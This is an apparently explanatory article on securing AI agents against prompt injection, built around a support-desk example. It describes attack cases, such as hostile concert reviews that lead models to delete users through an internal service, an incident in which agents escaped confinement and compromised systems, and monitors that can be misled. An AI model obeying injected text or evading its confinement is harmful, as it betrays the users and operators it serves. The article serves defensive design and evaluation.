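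The design also has to allow for human error. An employee may approve an email without reading it, an administrator may give the agent's account too many permissions, and a developer may leave a bug in the monitor. The shop can limit the damage by using more than one safeguard. If the agent can read only one customer's record, an employee who approves an email without reading it can leak at most that record.

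### Eleven attacks coded by principle

The researchers apply these principles to eleven attacks on products such as Copilot, ChatGPT and the code editor Cursor. A summary table marks the principles each attack violated, and a written description of each attack names them as well. The two versions disagree in places:

| Principle violated | Attacks according to the table | Attacks according to the text |
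|---|---|---|
| Secure information flow | 11 | 11 |
| Least privilege | 6 | 7 |
| Complete mediation | 3 | 4 |
| Protection of the trusted parts | 2 | 3 |
| Allowance for human error | 2 | 1 |

The text and the table differ on three attacks. For SpAIware, the attack on ChatGPT's memory, only the text lists a violation of least privilege, because the app could contact any server at any time. For an attack on Cursor, only the text lists violations of complete mediation and protection of the trusted parts. For an attack on Operator, OpenAI's browsing agent, only the table lists human error.

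These differences hardly change the ranking, but they show how much the labels depend on judgment. The paper doesn't report having two people label the attacks independently, as Shifat and colleagues did with security advisories. Other readers might have labelled some attacks differently. For example, Claude Code required approval for many commands that could contact unknown servers but let one through by mistake. This looks like a failure of complete mediation, yet neither the table nor the text includes it.

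Information flow appears in all eleven cases partly because the researchers interpret it broadly. They define it mainly as keeping sensitive information from leaking, but they also apply it to an attack on the coding agent Amp. The description of that attack mentions commands run on a developer's machine but no leak.

The researchers call the attacks representative without explaining how they chose them. Ten of the eleven come from Rehberger's blog, Embrace The Red, which the paper also lists as an author affiliation. Many of his posts are about getting agents to leak data, so the high count for information flow may reflect his interests as much as the weaknesses of agents in general. The sample doesn't include the theft of Drift's tokens, which didn't require misleading a model.

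The coding therefore shows that old security principles can describe new attacks, but not how often each principle fails in practice. It also doesn't test the proposed remedies, since nobody rebuilt the products and repeated the attacks. The researchers expect their suggested defences for Copilot to give only incomplete guarantees.

### The lethal trifecta

Many builders lack the time or expertise to apply all five principles, so people have proposed shorter rules. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, proposes that no agent should combine all three of his conditions for data theft, which are private data, untrusted content and external communication.

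Willison addresses the rule especially to people who connect tools themselves, because vendors can't protect them from a dangerous combination. He distrusts products that claim to catch 95% of attacks, a rate he calls "very much a failing grade" in web security. The kettle shop's agent has all three parts of that combination. The shop could remove one by letting the agent draft emails but not send them, if the console also stopped loading images from outside addresses.

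The rule addresses only data theft. An agent that can't send anything out could still replace Okafor's address with an impostor's or delete her record. Builders may also miss a way for data to get out, as happened in the leaks through a calendar event and a package service.

### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) covers more kinds of harm. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, it says, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

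- It can process untrustworthy inputs.
- It can access sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change state or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three should act only with a person's approval or some other reliable check. The shop's agent reads tickets from anyone and uses customer records, so an employee would have to approve each email and each change of address.

An agent can also switch between combinations during a session. In Meta's example, an agent first browses the web without access to private data, then permanently loses the ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. Hostile text from the web might still mislead the agent, but it could no longer send the data out.

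An agent with only two of the properties can still cause some kinds of harm. An agent that reads tickets and sends emails, but has no private data, could promise refunds that the shop never authorised. Meta acknowledges that the rule doesn't protect against an agent's own mistakes or excessive privileges.

It can also be hard to tell which properties an agent has. A reviewer who looked only at the settings of Cline's issue-sorting agent might have counted two properties and missed the shared cache that led to the third.

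The travel assistant in Meta's example reads the web and uses private information, and a person confirms every booking. Because of that confirmation, Meta counts the assistant as having only the first two properties, although it still makes bookings. The protection depends on the person's attention, and Meta mentions the risk of "a user blindly confirming" a warning.

### Dropping to the author's privileges

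David C also recommends that when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's privileges. This rule, which came from a discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista on X, directly addresses the confused deputy problem because an agent that reads email from strangers would then have no privileged tools.

OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) argues that security teams must verify whom an agent is acting for, because a valid credential may let the agent into a system but doesn't establish which actions somebody has authorised.

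As with ServiceNow's tickets, reading one person's text can cost the agent access that it needs, and each further author narrows its permissions:

P = U ∩ A₁ ∩ A₂ ∩ … ∩ Aₙ

U is the user's permissions, and each A is the permissions of one author. To handle Okafor's ticket, the agent read text written by Okafor and three other customers. Each customer may see only their own record, so no record is open to all four. The agent could therefore no longer look up Okafor's record or change her address.

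Giving each customer a separate context window would avoid this, but the agent would miss the note about free lids in an old ticket. The application also has to track who wrote each piece of text. If the shop's manager forwarded a stranger's email, a system that checks only the sender would give the stranger's words the manager's privileges.

### Whether better models would be enough

A separate monitor might not be worthwhile if models almost never obeyed hostile text. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test 72 injection scenarios ten times each. No attack succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode, in which a classifier reviews the agent's actions. Without these safeguards, attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded 0.09% of the time on average. The same attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol in 19.03% of attempts when the model had full access and in 5.83%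 with OpenAI's automatic review.

Claude's results are impressive, but Trajectory Labs had optimised the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7. An attacker who adapted them to the newer models might do better. Resistance also varies widely between companies, so a builder who relies on it has to check it again before changing suppliers.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* accepts that stronger models reduce successful attacks. It objects to using the model as the only security boundary, because instructions in ordinary language can be ambiguous and a model may respond differently to small changes in the input. The monitor matters most in the rare cases when the model fails.

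Some developers use a second model as the monitor, roughly as Anthropic's auto mode does. The position paper calls this unsatisfactory because attackers can mislead the second model too. Anthropic reduced its classifier's miss rate from 12% to 7% in tests with attacks from Apollo Research, a British AI safety company. Apollo designed these attacks to find failures, so the rate in ordinary use should be lower. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

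### Rules that are hard to write and costly to follow

A monitor needs exact rules, but people give agents tasks in ordinary language. Christodorescu and colleagues imagine a user who asks a browser agent to comment on a GitLab issue that the work is finished. A strict policy would let the agent do nothing on the site except open that issue and use its comment box. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the policy has to change. By then the context window contains text from outsiders, which could influence the new policy if a model writes it.

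Other rules depend on terms that a program can't easily check. A monitor can't enforce "Do not share sensitive data" until someone defines "sensitive". Models can help write formal rules, but they miss some. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) cites a system called AgentSpec whose generated rules had a recall of 70.96%, so nearly 30% of the necessary constraints were missing.

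The position paper concedes that this problem is unsolved. It proposes translating ordinary language into formal rules and then verifying the translation. However, the original wording can be ambiguous, so automatic verification would itself be uncertain, and a monitor could correctly enforce a bad policy.

The difficulty is greatest for general assistants, whose builders can't predict what users will ask. The kettle shop's developers know the agent's job, so they can write useful rules by hand. They might limit lookups to the customer whose ticket is open, emails to the address on file, and free parts to one per order. These rules can't detect false complaints, but they limit the harm that one can do.

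Strict rules can also stop legitimate work. A model mixes everything it reads, so information flow control currently has to assume that the model's output depends on all of its input. An email to Okafor would carry the labels of all four customers whose tickets the model had read, and a strict policy would block it. As the agent reads more, its outputs accumulate more labels until the labels no longer help distinguish safe outputs from unsafe ones, a problem researchers call label explosion.

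Builders can allow controlled exceptions, but somebody has to decide which ones are safe. Declassification lets the application release particular sensitive data, while endorsement lets it treat particular untrusted data as trusted for one purpose. For example, once Okafor has entered a code sent to her phone, the shop could endorse the address in her ticket, but only for changing her record.

Many systems leave such decisions to a person. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) describes agents that consider the labels when they plan, partly to reduce approval requests. It argues that information flow control can replace human approval for security purposes but not in general. The shop might still want an employee to read an apology before it goes out, even if sending it would break no security rule.

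### What happens when people approve actions

Wang and colleagues argue that agent security is fundamentally a problem of interaction between agents and people, because only users can say what they want. They examined 21 commercial and open-source agent systems as of April 2026. Fifteen asked for approval while the agent worked, 16 let users limit what the agent could access, and 14 let users write policies. None let users label data by how much they trusted it.

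Wang and colleagues interpret this as evidence that developers have learned from experience to depend on people. But an approval prompt is easy to build and moves responsibility to the user, so its popularity doesn't show that it works. They themselves consider current forms of human participation badly designed. Limits on what an agent can reach are also as much a part of the systems approach as of theirs.

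The largest test comes from Anthropic, which hired 1,053 professional testers who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the command in one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

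The testers worked in an environment made for the study, so they had less to lose than developers working on their own code. Anthropic also published the study to explain why it was replacing manual approval with the classifier. Both are reasons to be cautious about the exact figures, but the decline during a session is what one would expect if people stop reading repetitive prompts.

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of these requests are probably harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't by itself show carelessness. But users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents. A plan is easier to judge than a single command, although users may reject a plan because they prefer a different solution rather than because it is unsafe.

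Experienced people also skip checks. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers and found that 61% of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code still often approved at least one type of action without close review. Those who knew of security or privacy incidents did so more often than those who didn't. The survey data can't show why, but they give little support for the idea that awareness alone solves the problem.

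Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond the assistant's task, such as reading private messages or buying access to an airport lounge. People who had to decide on every action approved 40.3% of these seven. The rate falls to about 32% (66 of 204 requests) when one fairly harmless action, a call to an airport to confirm a flight, is excluded.

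Another group first set standing rules for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. Each rule could be "allow", "ask" or "never", and they chose "ask" for 114 of 140. When the assistant then asked about actions beyond its task, they approved 66.8%. Overall, their rate of blocking such actions was about 20 percentage points lower than that of people who had no rules. Yan recruited some of this group separately after the random assignment, so the comparison is not perfectly controlled. It still shows that letting people set rules doesn't help much if most of the rules postpone the decision.

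*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the actions were approved automatically, for instance because users had turned off approval prompts. In 31, the prompts showed a command but not its effect on the files. For example, a request to run a setup script may look routine whatever the script contains.

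Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They found that scrutiny varies with trust, time pressure and the importance of the task, and they recommend that tools not treat repeated approval as a stable preference. The kettle shop would therefore ask an employee to approve only unusual actions, such as sending an email to an address that isn't on file. The approval request should show whose record the email contains and whose ticket supplied the address. The shop should also choose permissions that limit the damage when the employee approves a harmful action anyway.

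### Agents that defeat their confinement

A capable agent might find a flaw in the monitor or a way around it. In 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped their confinement and compromised systems at Hugging Face. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* treats the incident as evidence that the protection was incomplete, not as proof that confinement can't work. This interpretation is reasonable but hard to refute, because anyone can explain an escape afterwards as a failure to apply some principle.

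The researchers' better argument is that builders can inspect and improve explicit rules. A reviewer can read a rule that limits lookups to one customer and test the code that enforces it. If the shop later forbids another action, its earlier prohibitions still hold as long as the enforcement works. Training doesn't guarantee this, because a model that gets better at resisting one kind of attack may get worse at resisting another.

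The size of the trusted part also matters. According to the paper, confinement is hard to build and check when it depends on large, general-purpose services. A coding agent that can run any program may have many ways to reach such services. The kettle shop's agent has a few tools and no shell, so its monitor might need only a short piece of code that compares customer numbers and email addresses. That would leave the model very little to attack, whatever it requested.

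## Tests of application designs that assume the model can be fooled

A builder who expects the model to obey hostile text sometimes needs to measure how often an attack then causes harm and how much ordinary work the agent can still do. Researchers have tested several designs this way, mostly on AgentDojo's simulated accounts. TicketOracle, an application without such protection, is a useful starting point because it shows how much depends on the model when the design doesn't limit the harm.

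### One application and seven models

Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian built TicketOracle, a website with an assistant that answers questions about concerts, such as the price of a ticket. The assistant has one tool, which fetches any web address the model supplies. The tool runs on the website's server, where it can reach an administrative service that outsiders can't contact. That service holds user records, can delete users, and trusts any request from the same machine. Anyone who gets the assistant to fetch the right address can therefore use its access to that service, which makes the assistant a confused deputy.

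In four scenarios, the attacker types into the chat to find out which services run on the server, read user records, delete a user, or make a similar change through an address that returns an empty reply. In the fifth, the attacker hides instructions in a concert review, and an honest user later asks about that concert. Each model was tested ten times on each scenario in April 2026, and the table shows how many attempts succeeded. The last column gives the results of the review attack with a stricter system prompt, which lists the permitted addresses and instructs the model to refuse all others.

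| Model | Find services | Read records | Delete a user | Change with empty reply | Hostile review | Hostile review, stricter prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 6 | 10 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen3 Coder 480B | 9 | 10 | 10 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 0 | 7 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-oss 120B | 3 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
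| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The application was the same in every row, so the large differences in the first five columns come from the models. A model's resistance also varied with the action. When the attacker typed into the chat, GPT-oss never revealed the user records but deleted a user every time. A builder who tested only whether the chat leaked records would have thought it safe. When the deletion went through an address that returned an empty reply, GPT-oss failed to carry it out in each of the ten attempts.

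The stricter prompt stopped every attack typed into the chat. Against the hostile review, it protected GPT-oss but made Llama more vulnerable. The review contained a claim that the list of permitted addresses now included the administrative service. Because the list existed only as text in the prompt, Llama could treat other text as an update to it, whereas hostile text could not have changed a list in the application's code.

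Ten attempts are too few to show that a model is safe. Even if the attempts were independent, a model with a 25% failure rate would pass all ten about 6% of the time. These attempts also ran one after another in a single conversation, and Claude's refusals became shorter as the request was repeated. The researchers did not adapt their attacks to the newer models.

They recommend that the tool accept only a concert's identifier and that the application build the address from it. Llama would then have no way to contact the administrative service, even if it followed the instructions in every hostile review. They did not test this version. A test with several applications as well as several models would show whether the change makes the choice of model matter less, and how many useful answers are lost.

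### Simple patterns

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six designs that follow the rule that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger an action with harmful consequences.

The simplest design is the action selector, in which the model chooses from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results. For example, a shop's chatbot might offer a link to the customer's last order or to the page for changing a password. Because this chatbot never reads the shop's old tickets, hostile text in them could not influence it, but it also could not use them to tell a customer that the manufacturer replaces cracked lids for free.

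With plan-then-execute, the model chooses its tool calls before it sees any of their results. If a user asks the agent to send today's schedule to their boss, the plan is to read the calendar and email the boss. A hostile calendar entry can't add another email, though it can change the text of the planned one. The protection is also weaker when the planned tools are powerful. An agent that plans to find and move some tax documents could be led to move other private files to a shared drive.

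In the map-reduce pattern, a separate copy of the model reads each document and returns a short answer, such as yes or no. If the kettle shop used a separate copy for each old ticket, a ticket containing hostile instructions could falsify only the answer about that ticket. Context minimisation removes text that the agent no longer needs. For example, a car dealer's chatbot could turn a customer's question into a database search and then delete the question, so that a demand in it for a huge discount cannot influence how the model presents the results.

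Willison proposed the dual LLM pattern in 2023. A privileged model uses tools but never reads untrusted text. That text goes to a quarantined model, which has no tools. The privileged model refers to the quarantined model's answer by a name, such as "reply", and ordinary software replaces the name with the answer when making the tool call.

This keeps hostile text from adding actions, but the text can still make a planned action harmful by changing its contents. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) gives an example in which the quarantined model reads private notes together with a hostile email. The model copies the notes into the reply, which the application then sends as planned.

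All six patterns make an agent less flexible. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider this necessary because they doubt that general-purpose agents built on current language models can offer reliable guarantees. The fifth pattern, code-then-execute, keeps the most flexibility by letting the model write a program as its plan. CaMeL is their example of this pattern.

### How CaMeL works

Edoardo Debenedetti, who also led the work on AgentDojo, published CaMeL with other researchers in 2025. The name stands for "Capabilities for Machine Learning". *CaMeLoT* (2026), which extends the design, describes how it combines the dual LLM pattern with information flow control:

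1. The privileged model receives the user's request and writes a plan in a restricted form of Python.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the plan and makes the tool calls.
3. When the plan needs something from untrusted text, the interpreter gives the text to the quarantined model, which returns a value such as a date or an address.
4. The interpreter stores the value with tags that record its provenance and restrict its use.
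5. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a short function that checks the tags on the inputs and allows or blocks the call.

The interpreter is the reference monitor in this design. The quarantined model can return a false value, but it can't give the privileged model new instructions. According to *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), a policy can block an email that shares a confidential document with an unauthorised recipient even if the address came from hostile text.

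### Okafor's ticket under CaMeL

At the kettle shop, the employee's request contains only a ticket number, so the privileged model has to plan without any information about what Okafor wants. The shop's developers could describe the usual kinds of ticket in the system prompt, and the model could write a plan with a branch for each.

The plan might first read the ticket and take the customer number from the ticket system. It would then have the quarantined model identify the kind of request and extract any new address. Next, it would look up the customer's record and save the new address if the ticket included that request. Finally, it would check old tickets for advice about lids, email the customer at the address on file, and show the employee a summary.

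Suppose a hostile ticket contains an instruction to retrieve another customer's record. The quarantined model may follow it, but that model has no tool for looking up records, and the plan includes a lookup only for the customer whose ticket is open. The attack fails because the privileged model wrote the plan before any ticket could influence it.

Now suppose the plan takes the reply address from the ticket, because customers sometimes ask for the answer to be sent to a different address. An attacker could write in Okafor's name and give their own address. The tags would show that the address came from an untrusted ticket and that the email contained Okafor's private data, so a suitable policy would block the email when the plan called the email tool.

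A false complaint could still succeed. If the writer says a kettle arrived cracked, the quarantined model correctly reports a request for a lid, and the plan sends one. CaMeL also can't distinguish an impostor's change of address from a genuine one. The shop could confirm the change with a code sent to Okafor's phone, but the developers would have to write that exception into the policy.

Hostile text could also make the summary misleading without changing any tool call. If the employee's browser loads images from the summary, the shop must also apply a policy to those image requests.

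### Why labels spread

CaMeL's tags do the same work as the labels in information flow control. At Microsoft, Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, built FIDES, an agent that can label data with its possible writers and permitted readers. When the agent combines two pieces of data, x and y, it calculates the new labels as

writers(x, y) = writers(x) ∪ writers(y)

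readers(x, y) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

If Okafor and the staff may read her record, and another customer and the staff may read his ticket, then only the staff may read a text based on both. As the agent reads more, the set of writers can only grow and the set of readers can only shrink.

In an ordinary agent, each tool call gets the combined label of everything in the context window, because any of it may have influenced the model. Once the agent has read one untrusted ticket, a rule that requires trusted input for important actions blocks all such actions, including those the employee asked for at the start.

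Costa and colleagues added such rules to an ordinary agent that used GPT-4o. When there were no attacks, the rules reduced the share of tasks the agent completed from 98.8% to 37.5% for banking and from 93.3% to 20.0% for Slack. Travel tasks were hardly affected because many of them needed only tools that the rules still allowed after the agent had read untrusted text.

FIDES slows this spread by hiding some data from the planning model. When a tool returns something that would make the conversation's label more restrictive, FIDES puts it in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can pass the variable to another tool without reading its contents. At the shop, the model might see a ticket's number and date but not the customer's words.

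Sometimes the model's next step depends on what a variable contains. FIDES can then have an isolated model answer a question about the contents in a fixed form, such as yes or no, or one option from a list. These answers carry only a few bits, which leaves little room for a hostile instruction. Builders can write an exception that lets these answers influence important actions but still blocks free text.

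For example, the shop could ask whether any old ticket says that the manufacturer replaces cracked lids for free. A "yes" could then go into the email to Okafor without any other customer's words. The exception limits how much an attacker can communicate, but even one bit can do damage if the question is whether to pay a refund.

Costa and colleagues left fixed-form answers out of their AgentDojo tests because most of the tasks didn't need them. The results therefore provide little evidence of how this exception would work at a support desk, where the text of a ticket often determines what the agent should do.

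### What the guarantees cover

These designs assume that the user's request and the tool descriptions are trustworthy. If an employee pastes a stranger's text into a request, the planning model directly reads any hostile instructions in it. The labels must also be correct. If the shop marked its whole customer database as trusted, the system would treat a hostile delivery note in a customer's record as the shop's own data.

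FIDES guarantees that the agent won't copy private data to someone who isn't allowed to read it, but an outsider may still infer something from the agent's choices. If the shop's agent emails a supplier only when a customer has complained before, the supplier learns about the earlier complaint even if the email never mentions it. Costa and colleagues accept this limit because a stricter rule would stop the agent from using almost any outside channel after it reads private data.

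CaMeL is designed to track such indirect flows, but *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) found gaps. When a step that depends on secret data changes a value, CaMeL marks that value as secret. If the secret data instead causes the program to skip the step, the value stays marked as public. Someone who sees that the value hasn't changed can infer something about the secret.

Retries can also leak private data. If a policy blocks a plan, software outside the interpreter lets the model try again. Whether an attempt was blocked can reveal one bit of the data, and repeated attempts could reveal the rest. These gaps are faults in ordinary software, so an application can have them even if it never trusts the model.

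Garby and colleagues built an agent, Randori, on a small programming language. They used a computer-checked proof to show that the language tracks labels correctly. Randori tests and repairs its plan on artificial data before it touches the real accounts, so error messages from those accounts never influence a retry. The proof still depends on developers labeling the sources correctly and putting checks on every sensitive tool.

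Randori also has a controlled exception, called endorsement. The model that writes the plan may mark certain untrusted data in advance as acceptable for a specific purpose, such as using an invoice to pay a bill. The guarantee against unauthorised actions does not cover endorsed data.

Some agents are harder to protect in this way. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* adapts the dual LLM pattern to agents that operate a screen. It restricts how the agent can call the quarantined model and adds redundant checks, but it doesn't attempt data policies like CaMeL's. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) addresses systems of several agents, in which hostile text from a database can pass from one agent to the next, much as a ticket did in Costello's ServiceNow test.

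### Designs tested across fifteen models

*CapLite* (Xu, Liu and Nakayama, 2026) varied both the model and the application, unlike the TicketOracle experiment. It tested six versions of an agent on AgentDojo with each of 15 downloadable models, most of them small.

In three of the protected versions, the agent's own model writes the rules that ordinary code enforces. The model writes a list of permissions in Progent, a graph of planned tool calls in IPIGuard, and an expected sequence of calls with a checklist for their inputs in DRIFT. The other protected versions are CaMeL and the researchers' design, CapLite.

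Before the model reads any outside text, CapLite has it list every change it will make. Code then allows a change only if each recipient, amount, destination or similar detail appears exactly in the user's request. Otherwise, the agent asks the user to confirm.

The table shows averages over the 15 models. Tokens measure how much text the models had to process, which largely determines the cost.

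| Design | Attack success rate | Tasks completed without an attack | Tokens per task | Tokens compared with no defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 16.66% | 59.4% | 28,000 | – |
| Progent | 4.85% | 43.8% | 63,400 | 2.3 times |
| IPIGuard | 3.12% | 40.1% | 60,500 | 2.2 times |
| DRIFT | 1.54% | 35.7% | 28,100 | About the same |
| CaMeL | 0.14% | 24.9% | 93,700 | 3.3 times |
| CapLite | 0% | 28.1% | 17,100 | 0.6 times |

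Without a defence, the attack success rate ranged from under 1% to 38%, depending on the model. With CaMeL it never exceeded 2%, and with CapLite it was zero for every model. The design thus removed most of the model's influence on security, but usefulness still depended on the model. Under attack, agents with CaMeL completed between 7% and 56% of their tasks.

CaMeL's average is low partly because the small models have trouble writing its plans, which are programs. On one model, 68% of the runs ended without a working plan, and each repair attempt used more tokens. With Gemma-4-12B, which writes these plans reliably, CaMeL completed 55.5% of tasks under attack, not far below the undefended agent's 63.4%. The loss with a stronger model will therefore probably be smaller than the average in the table.

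Rules written by the agent's own model gave weaker protection. Progent's permissions let attacks through on 14 of the 15 models, but blocked at least a quarter of the changes that agents tried to make under attack. In two model families, larger versions followed instructions in hostile text more often, and neither Progent nor IPIGuard compensated for this.

CapLite's attack success rate of zero covers only some harms. Hostile text can still change dates, the body of a message and the agent's final answer. Xu and colleagues left 20 cases out of that rate because the attacker only wanted a certain sentence in the final answer, which CapLite doesn't prevent. They also tried two attacks aimed at CapLite's design, and none of the 272 attempts succeeded.

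This design would work badly for the kettle shop. The model would have to list an address change before reading Okafor's ticket, and the employee's request doesn't contain the new address. The agent would have to ask the employee about every such change, which brings back the problem of people approving requests without reading them. In the tests, nobody answered these questions, so any task that raised one counted as failed.

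### Results with stronger models

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o on all four AgentDojo settings, and Garby and colleagues ran Randori and CaMeL with GPT-5.2 on the banking tasks. The two tests used different attacks and rules, so only rows from the same test are comparable.

| Test | Design | Successful attacks | Tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, four settings | No defence | 152 | 84% |
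| | Ordinary agent with label rules | 0 | 42% |
| | FIDES with label rules | 0 | 50% |
| GPT-5.2, banking | CaMeL without policies | 1 of 240 runs | 67% |
| | CaMeL with policies | 0 of 231 runs | 38% |
| | Randori | 2 of 432 runs | 75% |

The GPT-4o percentages are averages of the four settings. The zeros in that test depend on a manual review. AgentDojo counted three successful attacks against FIDES and 20 against the ordinary agent with rules, but the researchers judged that none was a real violation. Some attacks only changed the wording of a message, which the rules allowed. A company might object to such a change even if no private data leaked.

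Planning before reading stopped most of the banking attacks without relying on labels. Garby and colleagues found that in 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, the user's task gave the agent no reason to plan the action the attacker wanted. For example, a plan that only summarises past payments has no step that an attacker could use to steal money. This is why CaMeL without policies already resisted nearly every attack, and why CaMeL with policies seems to have been only a little more secure while completing far fewer tasks.

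That comparison probably understates how much the policies help. The attackers in AgentDojo did not write their texts to defeat CaMeL, and most of them asked for actions outside the plan. An attacker who knew CaMeL's design would try to change the recipient or amount in a planned action.

Both of Randori's failures came from one task, in which the user asks the agent to read a file and make the payment it describes. The attacker replaced the file's contents with a different payment request. Without endorsement, Randori would have refused the attacker's payment, but also the genuine one. With another model, Qwen3.7-plus, removing endorsement cut the number of completed tasks from 36 to 30 out of 48. Garby and colleagues think information flow control can't solve the problem of false documents like this one. The same case came up in CaMeL's original evaluation.

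In some tasks, the right actions depend on data the agent has yet to read. A support agent does such tasks all day, because its job is to act on what strangers write. Costa and colleagues put 44% of AgentDojo's banking tasks in this category, compared with 5% of the office tasks. This difference helps explain why people disagree about how much these designs reduce an agent's usefulness. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* describes CaMeL's effect on usefulness as comparatively modest, while Garby and colleagues found that its policies cut the number of completed banking tasks nearly in half. A builder can better judge the effect from results on tasks similar to their own.

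CaMeL's security also looks less perfect against newer attacks. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) reports that no attack from a selection of older test cases worked on a recent model, even without a defence. On newly written cases, 17.5% of attacks succeeded against the undefended agent and 2.5% against CaMeL, which completed 27.5% of its tasks. With PromptArmor, which screens text for injections, 7.5% of attacks succeeded and the agent completed 90% of its tasks.

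These percentages are all multiples of 2.5, which suggests about 40 cases, so CaMeL's advantage over PromptArmor may amount to two attacks. Given these numbers, many builders would still prefer the filter. However, an attacker can revise a text until the filter accepts it, and the same method can't add a step to a plan CaMeL has already made. The choice depends on whether the application faces attackers who will make that effort and how much harm one successful attack would do.

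### From benchmarks to products

The results for FIDES, Randori and CapLite come from simulated accounts. Microsoft has published FIDES's code with a tutorial, but this doesn't show that Copilot or any other product uses the design.

Some products use parts of these designs. The link rule OpenAI added after the ZombieAgent attack checks provenance for one kind of action, and ServiceNow's role filters restrict an agent regardless of its model's output. Neither measure tracks data through a whole task.

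Using a full design in a product would require labeling data that people collected over many years without recording who wrote it. In the kettle shop's database, a delivery note may contain a customer's words, an employee's, or both. The shop could treat all old notes as untrusted, but its policies would then block more legitimate work until employees had checked the notes they needed.
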